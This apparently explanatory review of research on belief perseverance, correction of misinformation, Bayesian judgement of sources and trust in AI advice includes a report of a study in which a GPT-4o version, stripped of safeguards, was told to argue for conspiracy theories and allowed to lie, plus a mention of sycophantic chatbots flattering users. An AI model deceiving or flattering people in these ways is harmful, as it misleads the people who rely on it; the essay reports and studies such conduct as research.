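After a debriefing, 84% of the gap remained among students who had written an explanation, compared with 45% among those who had not. These percentages are rough because each group had only ten people. The students also made predictions about four new trainees, and on this measure debriefed students who had written nothing hardly differed from each other. Writing an explanation thus made beliefs more persistent, although they persisted somewhat without it.

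The kind of explanation people give may also affect whether a belief survives. Some students gave a general reason, for example that firefighters must brave danger to save people, or that rash ones endanger everyone. Others only restated what the two cases showed. In the first experiment, students who gave general reasons held on to their beliefs more firmly. The theory predicts this, because a general reason still applies after the cases are withdrawn. The link was weaker in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

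The students could describe the debriefing accurately and none of them doubted it, but they thought it had little bearing on what was true of real firefighters. One student, whose cases had suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters, warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

Anderson and colleagues accept that a lasting change of belief can be appropriate, because the cases may have led a student to think of good reasons that she had overlooked, and the debriefing did not refute those reasons. However, students who read the opposite cases found equally persuasive reasons for the opposite conclusion. Each group had looked for reasons on one side only, so in terms of Bayes' rule, they had multiplied their odds only by likelihood ratios that favoured their theory.

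### The warehouse fire

Outside the laboratory, people more often meet false information in news reports that are later corrected. Psychologists call its lasting effect on reasoning the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, studied it with a series of short reports about a fire in a stationery warehouse. An early report says a short circuit near a closet may have started the fire, and another says the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Firefighters then describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, a police investigator announces that the closet was empty.

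Participants then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" In the first experiment, people who had read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that relied on the paint and gas or on careless storage. People who had read no correction gave 3.88, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet 80% of those who had read the correction recalled it. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all participants blamed the paint and gas. The discredited report influenced how people explained the details more than what they named as the cause.

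A third group read about paint and gas in a shop across the street, where they could not have caused the fire. Most of this group remembered the shop's contents, but they gave an average of only 1.13 such answers. So having the materials in mind was not enough to produce the effect. People drew on the false report because it explained the smoke and explosions.

If so, a correction should work better when it offers another cause. In the second experiment, some participants read only the correction, and others also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums.

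| What participants read | Answers relying on paint and gas | Answers relying on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The last row shows how often people who had never read about paint or gas gave answers in the first category, which included any mention of negligence. Relative to that baseline, the correction alone removed less than a tenth of the false report's influence, while the correction with signs of arson removed about three quarters. But people who read about the signs of arson still mentioned the paint and gas specifically about as often as those who read only the correction.

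The size of this effect depends partly on the story. Oily smoke and explosions are themselves evidence of something like paint and gas, so a careful reader might suspect that the investigator's second message was wrong. If the story also mentions signs of arson, the reader has a reason to accept the correction, because petrol would account for the smoke.

An older explanation was that people draw conclusions from the false report before the correction arrives, and later fail to find and revise them all. If so, an immediate correction should work better than a late one, since it leaves fewer conclusions to revise. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, compared the two and found no difference. Failures of memory may still contribute. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes accounts in which people recall the false claim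 without the correction, or forget which source said what. But the effect also appears in people who demonstrably remember the correction, and in people who were warned about the effect beforehand, as *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes.

### Correcting falsehoods from an AI

Recent work has begun to test whether falsehoods from an AI also continue to affect beliefs after they are corrected. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,092 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o (released by OpenAI in 2024) that had almost all of its safeguards removed. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory and allowed it to lie, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale.

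The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and another instance of the model rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In a second experiment, with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the deception. But comparing final belief with its starting level may be misleading, because the rebuttals also gave people new reasons to reject the theory. In a separate group, the model argued against the theory from the outset, and belief fell by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. People who had first heard the false case therefore ended up believing the theory 6 to 10 points more than people who had heard only the case against it. The two groups had different conversations,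 so this comparison is not a clean test, but some effect of the false case may have remained. The correction was also unusually thorough, so its success does not show that a brief apology from a chatbot would work as well.

### The backfire effect

For some years, many people thought that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this in 2010 and called it a backfire effect. They gave students mock news articles containing misleading political claims. One article quoted President George W. Bush in a way that suggested Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. For some students, the article also reported that American investigators had found no stockpiles. On average, conservatives who read this correction agreed more that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not read it.

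Nyhan and Reifler found a similar result for the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue, but their evidence was mixed. A correction about stem-cell research did not make liberals more mistaken, and the Iraq result did not reappear among conservatives as a whole when the researchers repeated the test with different wording. The groups were also small, and chance alone can make a correction seem to backfire in a small group.

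Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments published in 2019, they tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people. They found no backfire, even though they had chosen many issues on which it seemed likely. In a further study with Nyhan and Reifler, they tested corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. The corrections made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their opinion of him.

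Other researchers had suggested that familiarity could produce the same result. A correction has to repeat the false claim, and people may mistake a familiar claim for a true one. Journalists and educators were therefore often warned against repeating myths. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration of this effect to an unpublished manuscript. In that study, people read a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts, and half an hour later they misremembered many of the myths as facts. A 2017 study also reported that vaccine corrections backfired, but when Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated it in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, they did not find the effect.

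A 2020 review by Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer found that many attempts to replicate backfire effects had failed, and that no group of people showed them consistently. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that the effect does not explain why political misperceptions last.

The evidence that corrections work incompletely is much stronger than the evidence that they backfire. People usually move toward the evidence when they read a correction, as they did when Guess and Coppock varied the evidence about the death penalty, but they often stop short. In a 2019 meta-analysis summarised in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation without fully erasing it, and that their success depends partly on timing, the credibility of the source and how well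 the message fits the audience's worldview. Avoiding a correction for fear that it will backfire is therefore probably a mistake.

### Considering the opposite

Anderson and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that if people keep a belief because they have explained only one side, they might give it up more easily after explaining the other. Anderson tested this in a 1982 study. He had some people explain the opposite relationship after they had formed a theory about firefighters, and had others consider both possibilities before they saw any cases. Both exercises reduced perseverance.

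In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston applied the same idea to biased reading by repeating the death-penalty experiment with three groups. They asked one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked another to consider at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The third group received neither instruction.

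People who tried to be unbiased still favoured the study that agreed with them, much like those who had received no instruction. This favouritism disappeared among people who considered the opposite. Considering the opposite also helped more than trying to be fair in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

The difference makes sense if, as Kunda argued, people already think they are being objective. Telling them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do. Asking how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite gives them a specific check, and a supporter who tries it may notice that he would have excused the same flaw in a study he liked. The 1984 experiments tested how people judge new evidence, so the support for using this technique on beliefs whose evidence has already been discredited comes mainly from Anderson's smaller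 body of work.

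## When is it reasonable to doubt evidence that contradicts a belief?

A thermometer that reads 60°C in a comfortable room is probably broken. Anyone who concludes this is rightly using a prior belief to reject evidence. Evidence bears on its source as well as on the claim, because an unlikely report is more likely to come from a bad source than from a good one. Some behaviour in the classic experiments may therefore be reasonable, such as students' low opinion of studies that contradicted their view of the death penalty. To find out how much doubt is justified, we have to work out what a person should conclude about the claim and the source together.

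### Judging a claim and its source together

Suppose a woman is 80% sure that a claim is true and asks an AI about it. She has never used this AI before, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is right 90% of the time and a 50% chance that its answers are no better than coin flips. The table shows the probability, before the AI replies, of each combination of a true or false claim and a reliable or unreliable AI. Each probability is then split by whether the AI says the claim is true or false.

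| Claim | AI | Before the reply | AI agrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% accurate | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| True | Coin flip | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False | 90% accurate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| False | Coin flip | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If the AI agrees, her belief in the claim should rise to (0.36 + 0.20)/0.62, or 90%. Her belief that the AI is the accurate kind should rise from 50% to (0.36 + 0.01)/0.62, or 60%. If the AI disagrees, the same calculation shows that her belief in the claim should fall to 63% and her belief that the AI is the accurate kind should fall to 34%.

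Trusting an AI more when it agrees with you is not by itself a bias. Someone who thinks a claim is probably true can reasonably trust an AI more for confirming it, because an accurate AI would usually confirm a true claim.

She should still take the AI's reply into account, despite her doubts about the AI. Before the reply, she expected the AI to be right 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%. That makes the likelihood ratio of its reply 7/3, and dividing her odds of 4 to 1 by 7/3 gives the same 63%. Suppose she instead reasoned that the AI must be poor because it disagreed with her, lowered her estimate of its accuracy to 64%, and only then weighed its reply. She would end up 70% sure of the claim, which is too high because she would have used her prior belief twice, once to judge the AI and again to judge the claim.

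She should use what she has learned about the AI when she weighs its next answer. On an unrelated question, its answer has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 if it agreed with her the first time and about 1.8 if it disagreed.

How much she learns about the AI depends on how sure she was of the claim. If she were 50% sure, she would learn nothing about the AI's accuracy from its reply. If she were 99% sure and the AI disagreed, her confidence that it is accurate would fall to 18%. Someone who is 80% sure that the claim is false would draw the opposite conclusion about the AI from the same reply, and would be equally justified.

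### A test for bias

Since a reasonable person can trust an agreeing source more, researchers need another way to recognise bias. One test compares a person's belief now with the belief she expects to have after the reply:

P(claim) = P(agrees) × P(claim | agrees) + P(disagrees) × P(claim | disagrees)

In the example, 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.80. The first product is the probability that the claim is true and the AI agrees, and the second is the probability that the claim is true and the AI disagrees. Together they cover every case in which the claim is true, so they must add up to her present belief in it. Her belief that the AI is accurate follows the same rule: 0.62 × 0.597 + 0.38 × 0.342 = 0.50. Mathematicians call this rule the martingale property.

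So anyone whose confidence would rise if the AI agreed must lose confidence if it disagrees. If she thinks agreement is more likely, the loss should be larger than the gain. Here she starts at 80% and either gains 10 points or loses 17. Now suppose she would rise to 90% if the AI agreed but stay at 80% if it disagreed. She would be biased, because she could predict before seeing the AI's answer that consulting it would raise her confidence to 86% on average.

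The test is hard to apply because it depends on how often a person expects the AI to agree with her, which researchers rarely measure. Someone whose confidence rises 10 points when the AI agrees and falls only one point when it disagrees would look biased, but she would pass the test if she had expected the AI to agree one time in eleven. Without knowing people's expectations, researchers can be sure of a bias only when agreement raises confidence and disagreement does not lower it. Each person also sees only one reply to a question, so researchers must either ask people in advance what they would believe after each possible reply, or assign replies at random and compare groups.

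A person can pass the test without reasoning well. Someone who ignores every reply passes, because her belief never changes. The test also does not show why a person fails, since she may use her prior belief twice because she is confused or, just as easily, because she wants to be right.

### Can the same evidence rightly drive people apart?

In the example, a person who is 80% sure of the claim and one who is only 20% sure disagree about the quality of an AI that calls it true. Yet both should become more confident in the claim, rising to 90% and 37%. Many psychologists assumed that the same evidence should always move people's beliefs in the same direction, and that two people who move further apart cannot both be reasoning correctly.

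*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people can reasonably move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. They must move in the same direction if they agree on how probable the evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false, because they then have the same likelihood ratio. But they may disagree about something else that affects the evidence. In the paper's example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite.

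They then apply the idea to the death-penalty experiment and its two conflicting studies. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but also 80% sure that most experts believe it does not. Bob has the opposite beliefs. Both assume that a study's result is correct 90% of the time when the experts are right, but only half the time when the experts are wrong, because their bias distorts the research.

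Two studies will then contradict each other 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong, so contradictory results are evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice and Bob each think the experts probably disagree with them, so these results make each more confident. By Bayes' rule, Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

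This still passes the expected-belief test. Under Alice's model, her belief would drop to 75% on average if the two studies agreed with each other, which offsets her gain when they conflict. That gain is justified only if she did not know beforehand that she would read one study on each side.

Jern and colleagues do not claim that the students reasoned this way, only that the results cannot prove they were irrational, because nobody asked them what they assumed about experts or research. The example also did not need carefully chosen numbers. When they filled in the probabilities of such models at random, people's beliefs moved apart in between 5% and 12% of cases. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) applies the same kind of model to disagreement about climate change.

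Jern and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs diverge when Bayes' rule implies they should. They gave 417 people recruited online an invented medical problem in which a patient had one of four diseases, grouped into two classes. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, said which class was more likely, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result indicated the most common disease in the likelier class and the other indicated a rare disease in the other class. The rare-disease result was probably wrong, so participants should have become surer of their first answer. In another condition, the results indicated a different pair of diseases, and participants should have become less sure. In a control condition, each result indicated only a class, so participants' confidence should not have changed.

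Some participants first had to say which test was more likely to be right. Of these, 43% became surer when they should have, compared with 22% in the control condition, and 63% became less sure when they should have, compared with 39%. Participants who were not asked this question shifted in the same directions, but their most common response was to become less sure, even when they should have become surer. Prior beliefs thus affected how people read contradictory evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires, although many individuals got it wrong.

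In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst objects that models like this one cannot justify polarization that people can see coming. Standard Bayesian theory requires a person's opinion to match her own estimate of her future rational opinion. Yet people can often predict how their choices will change their views, as when someone knows that joining a political group will probably make her agree with it more. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that most rational explanations of polarization miss this problem. He rejects the requirement, and with it the assumption behind the test by expected belief, rather than concluding that these people are irrational. Researchers who use the test to accuse people of bias are therefore relying on the usual standard, but one that some philosophers dispute.

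### Can an experiment isolate a motive?

Even a clear case of bias may not come from wanting a particular conclusion, because people who want different conclusions usually also start with different beliefs, including beliefs about which sources are competent. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that the standard study designs therefore often cannot show that a political motive caused the result. Andrew Little went further in a 2021 paper, whose title calls directional motives and different priors "observationally equivalent".

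If a person thinks a claim is exactly as likely to be true as false, a source's reply gives her no evidence about whether the source is reliable, so any change in her trust needs another explanation. Michael Thaler used this idea in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked people factual questions on political topics and had them state a median, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was above or below their median, and judged whether it came from a reliable source. Although they had considered both possibilities equally likely, they trusted messages that suited their politics more than messages that didn't. Their prior beliefs about the answer cannot easily explain this difference. The design assumes that people stated their medians accurately and had no other reason to expect false news to favour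 one side.

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, varied how much people stood to gain from being accurate. If someone knows that an opponent's advice is good but dislikes following it, a large enough reward for accuracy should get her to follow it. But if she sincerely thinks the opponent is incompetent, the reward should not change how she treats his advice compared with an ally's.

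In early 2021, 1,605 left-leaning Democrats and 1,601 right-leaning Republicans rated the truth of ten nonpolitical headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. One headline quoted a cardiologist who advised against the keto diet. After each rating, participants saw another person's rating and then rated the headline again. Zhang and Rand described this adviser as either a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden or a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump. The advisers were real people from an earlier study, and Zhang and Rand chose ratings that matched the average of professional fact-checkers, so everyone received equally good advice. Some participants could earn up to $10 for their final rating, and others only one cent.

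Democrats moved less toward the advice when it came from a Republican, while Republicans treated both kinds of adviser about equally. The larger reward did not noticeably narrow the gap among Democrats. Democrats also thought that members of their own party were better at the task, although the two parties' first ratings were almost identical in accuracy. Paying people up to $10 for correctly answering which party was better did not change their answers.

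Zhang and Rand told participants that one party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons. People raised their opinion of their own party by about 12 percentage points when the news favoured it, and of the other party by about 19 points when the news favoured that one. People should change their opinions more after news they did not expect, so the larger change does not mean that they were biased against their own side. Zhang and Rand say they cannot tell whether either change was the right size, because that depends on how certain people were of their stated beliefs.

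The results suggest that Democrats discounted Republican advice because they sincerely, though wrongly, thought it was worse. But a sincere belief may have begun as wishful thinking years earlier, which the experiment could not test. Ten dollars may also have been too little to overcome a strong dislike. The finding matters for how to respond to such discounting, because people who are merely mistaken about an adviser may accept good evidence of its competence.

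### Do people judge an adviser by whether it agrees?

Economists have long worried that people reward advisers for confirming what they already think. If clients take agreement as a sign of competence, advisers have a reason to say what clients expect. In laboratory sessions in Toulouse between 2021 and 2024, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova tested whether clients make this inference (*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, 2026).

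A computer drew a ball from a jar of ten, with either six or seven green and the rest blue. Participants earned money for guessing its colour. A simple computer program, shown on screen as a robot, gave them advice. The robot was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective robot was right half the time. Participants knew all these probabilities. After using one free piece of advice, they could buy more from the same robot for a second draw.

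People judging a robot's advice face the same problem as the woman with the AI. With seven green balls, they should think the robot 58% likely to be perfect after it says green and 38% likely after it says blue. Among 99 people who stated their beliefs about the robot, the gap was 4.8 points instead of about 21. With six green balls, the gap should have been 10 points, but Bregolin and colleagues found no reliable difference. About half the participants did not change their opinion of the robot at all based on its advice. Among all 307 participants, people were no more likely to buy advice from a robot that had said green than from one that had said blue.

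Participants usually followed the robot's advice, and did so more often when it named the more common colour. So they sensibly combined the advice with their prior belief about the ball, but mostly failed to use that belief to judge the robot. The experimenters did not pay for accurate answers about the robot's quality, which may have made people less careful. Bregolin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people who were paid to assess advisers, and who knew the true colour, ranked them roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

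The rational defence of people's trust in sources that agree with them may show that greater trust is justified. But if people rarely make the calculation it relies on, it may not explain why they trust those sources.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied instead how advice from an AI of uncertain quality changes belief in a claim. Each of 377 Americans saw 160 photographs of faces and stated, for each one, the probability that the person was over 21. They then received advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The advice came from a real model, published in 2018, that estimates age from photographs and was right about 76% of the time on these faces. Half the participants knew nothing about its accuracy. The others knew its overall accuracy and that it correctly recognised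 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

Participants who were already nearly certain hardly changed their answers when the AI agreed with them, which is reasonable because they had little room to become more certain. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their answers a lot. The table compares their average answers with the answers Bayes' rule would give if the AI's mistakes were unrelated to how the face looked to the participant.

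| First belief that the person was over 21 | AI's advice | Bayes' rule | Average second belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

People near the middle moved much too little, as in the bookbag experiments, but those near the extremes moved too much. The nearly certain participants also fail the expected-belief test, but in the opposite direction from someone who clings to a belief. A person who is 97.6% sure that a face is over 21, and who knows the AI's error rates, should expect it to disagree about 19% of the time. Participants like her became less than one percentage point more sure when the AI agreed and 20 points less sure when it disagreed, so she could expect the AI to make her about three points less sure on average.

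This does not necessarily mean that they trusted the AI too much. Participants typically gave their first answer within four seconds, and many extreme answers may have been hasty. Disagreement could have made them look at the face again, which would have given them new evidence. Participants also differed widely, which cannot be seen from the averages. Second answers were identical to first answers in 79% of cases, and 32 participants never changed an answer.

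Telling participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their beliefs. Kovach and colleagues think people treated the advice less as evidence of a certain strength than as a statement to reconcile with their own view. "More likely Over 21" is compatible with any probability above 50%, so someone whose estimate is already above 50% has no reason to change it, while someone at 2.5% moves part of the way toward 50%. This rule fitted the average answers much better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did. However, two of the three researchers had helped develop the rule, and the Bayesian version better described about a third of participants.

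Kovach and colleagues also explain why Bayes' rule is hard to test here. An AI may misjudge the same confusing faces that people do, so its advice may have a different likelihood ratio for each photograph. A researcher who doesn't know those ratios can reconcile almost any change of belief with Bayes' rule. The exceptions are changes from beliefs of exactly 0% or 100%, which no evidence should alter, but someone who moves a slider to 0 may not mean she is absolutely certain.

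Participants in both experiments had little reason to care which answer was true, since the questions were about coloured balls and the ages of strangers. People may respond differently when advice concerns opinions they already hold. Bregolin and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun, in which people rated financial advice considerably higher when it matched their existing beliefs about how best to invest.

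## Do people trust an AI more when it agrees with them?

Unlike someone guessing the colour of a ball, a police officer or psychologist who receives advice from an AI usually has relevant experience and a view of the case already, often with good grounds. Researchers have therefore tested whether professionals trust an AI more when its advice fits their own judgment, and most of these studies found that they do. It is much harder to show that this extra trust is a mistake, because a person with good grounds for a view should also think better of a source that shares it.

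### Police officers and escape routes

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers in May and June 2021. The officers read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, in which they had to help close off the area. A mock AI, based on a system that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places for the officer to go.

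Earlier interviews had shown which place officers would normally prefer. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by highway in fast cars. A place near the highway therefore fitted their judgment, and the other place did not. Chance decided which place the AI recommended and whether it gave a reason. One reason was that robbers often flee by highway, and another was that the offenders would be unable to reach the neighbouring town. Officers chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 (none at all) to 7 (complete). They completed 294 scenarios in total, with these average ratings:

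| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice went against officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice fitted officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted the AI about 0.38 points more when its advice matched their usual judgment (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), a modest effect of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Even unexplained advice that went against their judgment scored 4.73, well above the midpoint of 4, so the ratings don't support Selten and colleagues' claim that officers trusted only the recommendations that confirmed what they already thought.

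Officers who trusted a recommendation more were somewhat more likely to follow it, with the odds just over a quarter higher for each extra point of trust. That estimate is very imprecise, but it implies that a gain of 0.38 points in trust would raise the odds by only about 10%.

The researchers inferred each officer's judgment from what officers generally said, rather than asking each one before showing the advice. Any officer who preferred the other place would have blurred the comparison, so the real effect of agreement could be larger. But it could also be smaller, because among officers who saw no explanation, those who received advice that matched their judgment reported more trust in technology generally. That difference was under 0.6 points, but the same two groups differed by only 0.53 points in their trust in the recommendation. Selten and colleagues think the difference in general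 trust had little influence, and suggest that the advice itself may have caused it.

The officers may also have been right to trust the AI less when it disagreed with them. If robbers nearly always take the highway, an AI that sends officers elsewhere is probably mistaken. One of the rated statements was that the AI had given a correct recommendation. An officer who prefers the highway can hardly agree with that as strongly when the AI recommends somewhere else, so part of the trust score just reflects the officer's opinion about the escape route. Since the crimes were invented, neither place was correct, and the study can't show whether trusting advice the officers agreed with led to worse decisions.

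Explanations raised trust by an average of 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. But the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the study does not rule out an effect as large as that of agreement. The explanations were also only a sentence long, and some told officers little they didn't already believe, such as that robbers use the highway.

Selten and colleagues conclude that keeping officers in charge of decisions can help catch some of an AI's mistakes, because officers can compare its advice with their experience. But officers will probably miss mistakes that match their own prejudices, and they may resist an AI whose designers have removed such prejudices.

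### Psychologists and pathologists

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan in which mental-health professionals and students read about a patient, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then saw a triage recommendation from a mock AI. Participants rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis.

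This design improves on the police study because the researchers knew what each participant thought before seeing the advice. Participants who accept matching advice keep the answer they already had, so a high acceptance rate for such advice still shows little about reliance. A low acceptance rate for conflicting advice is more informative, but whether it is a problem depends on how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the participant.

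Agreement is most obviously harmful when the person and the AI are both wrong. In 2025 Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. When the AI's advice mirrored a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation. Time pressure seemed to weaken the effect, though they had thought it might strengthen it.

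False confirmation can happen even when people reason without bias. A pathologist can't tell which of her estimates are wrong, and if an AI is usually right, its agreement is a good reason to feel surer. How much surer she should feel depends on whether the AI tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose she is right on 70% of two-option questions and the AI is right on 80%. The table compares an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to hers with one that also gets half of the questions she misses wrong.

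| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Only the person right | 14% | 5% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 15% |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 90% | 81% |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 63% | 75% |

Each AI is right 80% of the time, but the first could falsely confirm a person's answer on only 6% of questions, while the second could do so on 15%. If she assumes that the second AI's mistakes are unrelated to hers, she will be too confident when it agrees with her. She will also take its disagreement too lightly, because an AI that makes many of the same mistakes she does is more likely to be right when it contradicts her.

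Shared mistakes are quite plausible. Selten and colleagues note that AI systems often reproduce human biases because developers train them on data that people produced. Evidence also suggests that people overlook this kind of dependence between human advisers. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Ilan Yaniv and others in which people were confident in agreeing opinions even when those opinions were redundant.

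### Advice that matches a stereotype

Experience of robberies is a fair reason to doubt an AI, and a much better one than an ethnic stereotype. A government that uses algorithms to make its decisions more neutral would not want officials to follow the advice only when it fits their prejudices. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. They tested for it in the Netherlands, along with automation bias, which is deferring to an automated system instead of checking other available evidence.

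Participants in these survey experiments saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about a case. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The second and third experiments also varied the ethnic background of the person the case was about.

| Experiment | Participants | Did people follow an algorithm more than a human expert? | Did people follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
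|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | No evidence of this | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | No evidence of this | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence of this | No evidence of this |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected algorithms to make selective adherence worse. Because an algorithm seems neutral, its advice could seem to justify acting on a prejudice people already had. People may also feel less responsible for a decision when a machine seems to be in charge. In the second experiment, however, stereotypes did not affect people's use of an algorithm's advice significantly more than their use of a human expert's. The algorithm did not remove the bias, but there was no good evidence that it made the bias worse.

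The third experiment took place shortly after a political scandal over childcare benefits. Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials' decisions had discriminated against minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms, and that this is why they did not favour advice that matched stereotypes.

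This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because the second and third experiments took place at different times and with different groups of people. Civil servants might have treated the advice fairly before the scandal too, because of their training or because they are used to justifying decisions about strangers. They may also have recognised what the survey was about and given the answer they thought a civil servant should give. Testing civil servants before the scandal, or citizens after it, would have helped separate these possibilities. If the explanation is right, people can learn to resist this bias, which is fairly encouraging, but it would still be unclear how long the lesson lasts once the scandal is out of the news.

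The null result on automation bias is limited because the researchers compared an algorithm with a human expert. People who deferred far too much to both would have shown no automation bias on this test. The next section covers experiments that directly measure how often people follow an AI that is wrong.

### Political and moral verdicts

An AI's output can also support one side of a political disagreement. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, studied this in three experiments with 804 people. The scenarios described fictional organisations that used a reliable AI to look for unusual patterns in employees' decisions. In one, the AI found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it found that a judge ruled against corporations in pollution cases far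 more often than average.

The first finding fits liberal concerns and the second conservative ones. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the employee should be investigated, that they trusted the AI's judgment and that the AI was being fair. The scenarios described a simple pattern-detection system because participants might have brought other assumptions to a more humanlike chatbot.

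People's answers depended partly on how positive they were about AI in general. Even after Liu and Moore controlled for this, all three measures also depended on whether the AI's verdict fitted people's political and moral beliefs. In the first two experiments, Liu and Moore inferred the fit from people's overall political orientation. In the third, they asked for people's views on the particular issues, so they didn't have to assume that all conservatives think alike about environmental protection.

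Willingness to investigate is an ambiguous measure of trust. A liberal might accept that a judge rules against polluters unusually often and still see no reason to investigate, because she may think the other judges are too lenient. Her reluctance would then reflect her values rather than distrust of the AI. The ratings of trust and fairness are better evidence that people judged the AI by its conclusion. But like the political studies in earlier sections, these experiments don't show that people's wishes caused those judgments, because liberals and conservatives may sincerely differ about how common each kind of prejudice is.

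Liu and Moore worry that people will accept an AI as independent when it supports them and dismiss it as biased when it doesn't, in which case it could not mediate between them. Vladimir Hedrih describes a similar reaction to chatbots. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, participants in three experiments saw chatbots that flattered them as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. (A later section covers AI that tends to agree with its user.)

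People seem to trust an AI more when it shares their opinions, but evidently not when it shares their personality. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants discussed topics with a model that came across as either extraverted or introverted. The introverted model seemed less competent to introverted participants than to extraverted ones.

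### What agreement does to confidence

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues studied changes in people's own answers and their confidence in them, rather than their ratings of trust in an AI. The 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and answered again.

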